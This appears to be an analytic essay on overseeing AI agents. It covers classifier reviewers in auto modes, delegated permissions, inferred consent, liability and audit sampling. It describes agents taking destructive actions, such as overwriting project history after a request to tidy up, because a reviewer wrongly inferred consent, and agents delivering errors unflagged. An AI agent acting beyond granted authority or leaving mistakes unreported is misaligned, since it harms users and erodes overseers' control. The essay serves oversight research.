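Economists have disagreed about how serious control loss is. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that it needn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but may if they can. By that argument, unannounced audits of agents' work would usefully supplement reviewers that check only certain kinds of action. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) simulated hierarchies in which the quality of communication between layers changes over time, and concluded that every hierarchy eventually loses control. That is a conjecture about human organisations, and nobody has tested it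 on agents.

When agents delegate to other agents, permissions can be protected more reliably than the user's intentions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes letting an agent pass on only part of its own authority. An agent further down the chain may still misunderstand what the user wanted, but it can do only what the user and every agent above it were allowed to do.

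### What a reviewer can't settle

A reviewer can judge whether an action is risky, but it can't supply a preference or permission that the person hasn't given. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

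The classifier's written rules for consent are strict. According to Anthropic, a general request to clean up doesn't authorise a destructive action, but a message that names the exact action does. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier is supposed to block some actions, such as sending confidential data outside the company, whatever the user has said.

Accepting the risk of a loss also takes authority. A reviewer might correctly calculate that deleting old backups would save $400 a month and carry a 1% chance of losing something worth $30,000. Deleting them may be sensible, but someone responsible for the data has to accept that risk. They can do so in advance by writing a rule that the agent may delete backups older than a year, which the reviewer can then apply. Companies have to be careful about who can write such rules. In auto mode, an individual developer can add an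 exception that overrides the company's ordinary blocks, but not those it has made absolute.

A system can also try to infer people's preferences from their past behavior. *Hedwig* (2026) uses past approvals to estimate how often someone wants an agent to check in. A simulated user who had approved 95% of requests got fewer check-ins on low-risk plans, though signs of serious risk still triggered one. Such a system could mistake a tired user for a relaxed one, a risk that Salerno and colleagues describe.

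Auto mode may even make it harder for people to state their preferences, because it encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. If the agent guesses the wrong time zone for a sales report, it will deliver the report with the error unflagged, because the report contains no dangerous command for the classifier to catch.

### Who answers for a decision nobody saw?

Taylor's manager didn't see the routine cases either, but he answered for the standards and for the people who applied them. By the same logic, whoever decides that an AI reviewer may settle a class of actions should answer for what it lets through. This is easy to apply to a company that has turned on auto mode and written its own rules, but harder to apply to someone who installs Claude Code and gets auto mode by default, since Anthropic chose both the mode and the rules. Anthropic warns in its documentation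 that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations, which leaves much of the remaining risk with the user. Passi and Singh's worry that users will be blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented applies here too.

The law is still developing. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its chatbot gave a customer about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned what a company owes its customers, so it doesn't settle how an employee, an employer and the developer of an AI reviewer should share the cost of a deleted database.

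Whoever is responsible needs a record of what the reviewer decided. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions for the user, although the harm comes from the ones it allowed. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default. Tallam proposes a tamper-evident record of every decision, but has tested only the core of the system, and not with working agents. Someone also has to read the records. If seven of the 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot were mistakes, a person who checked a random 5% would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one. They would have to check about 250 approvals for a 95% chance.
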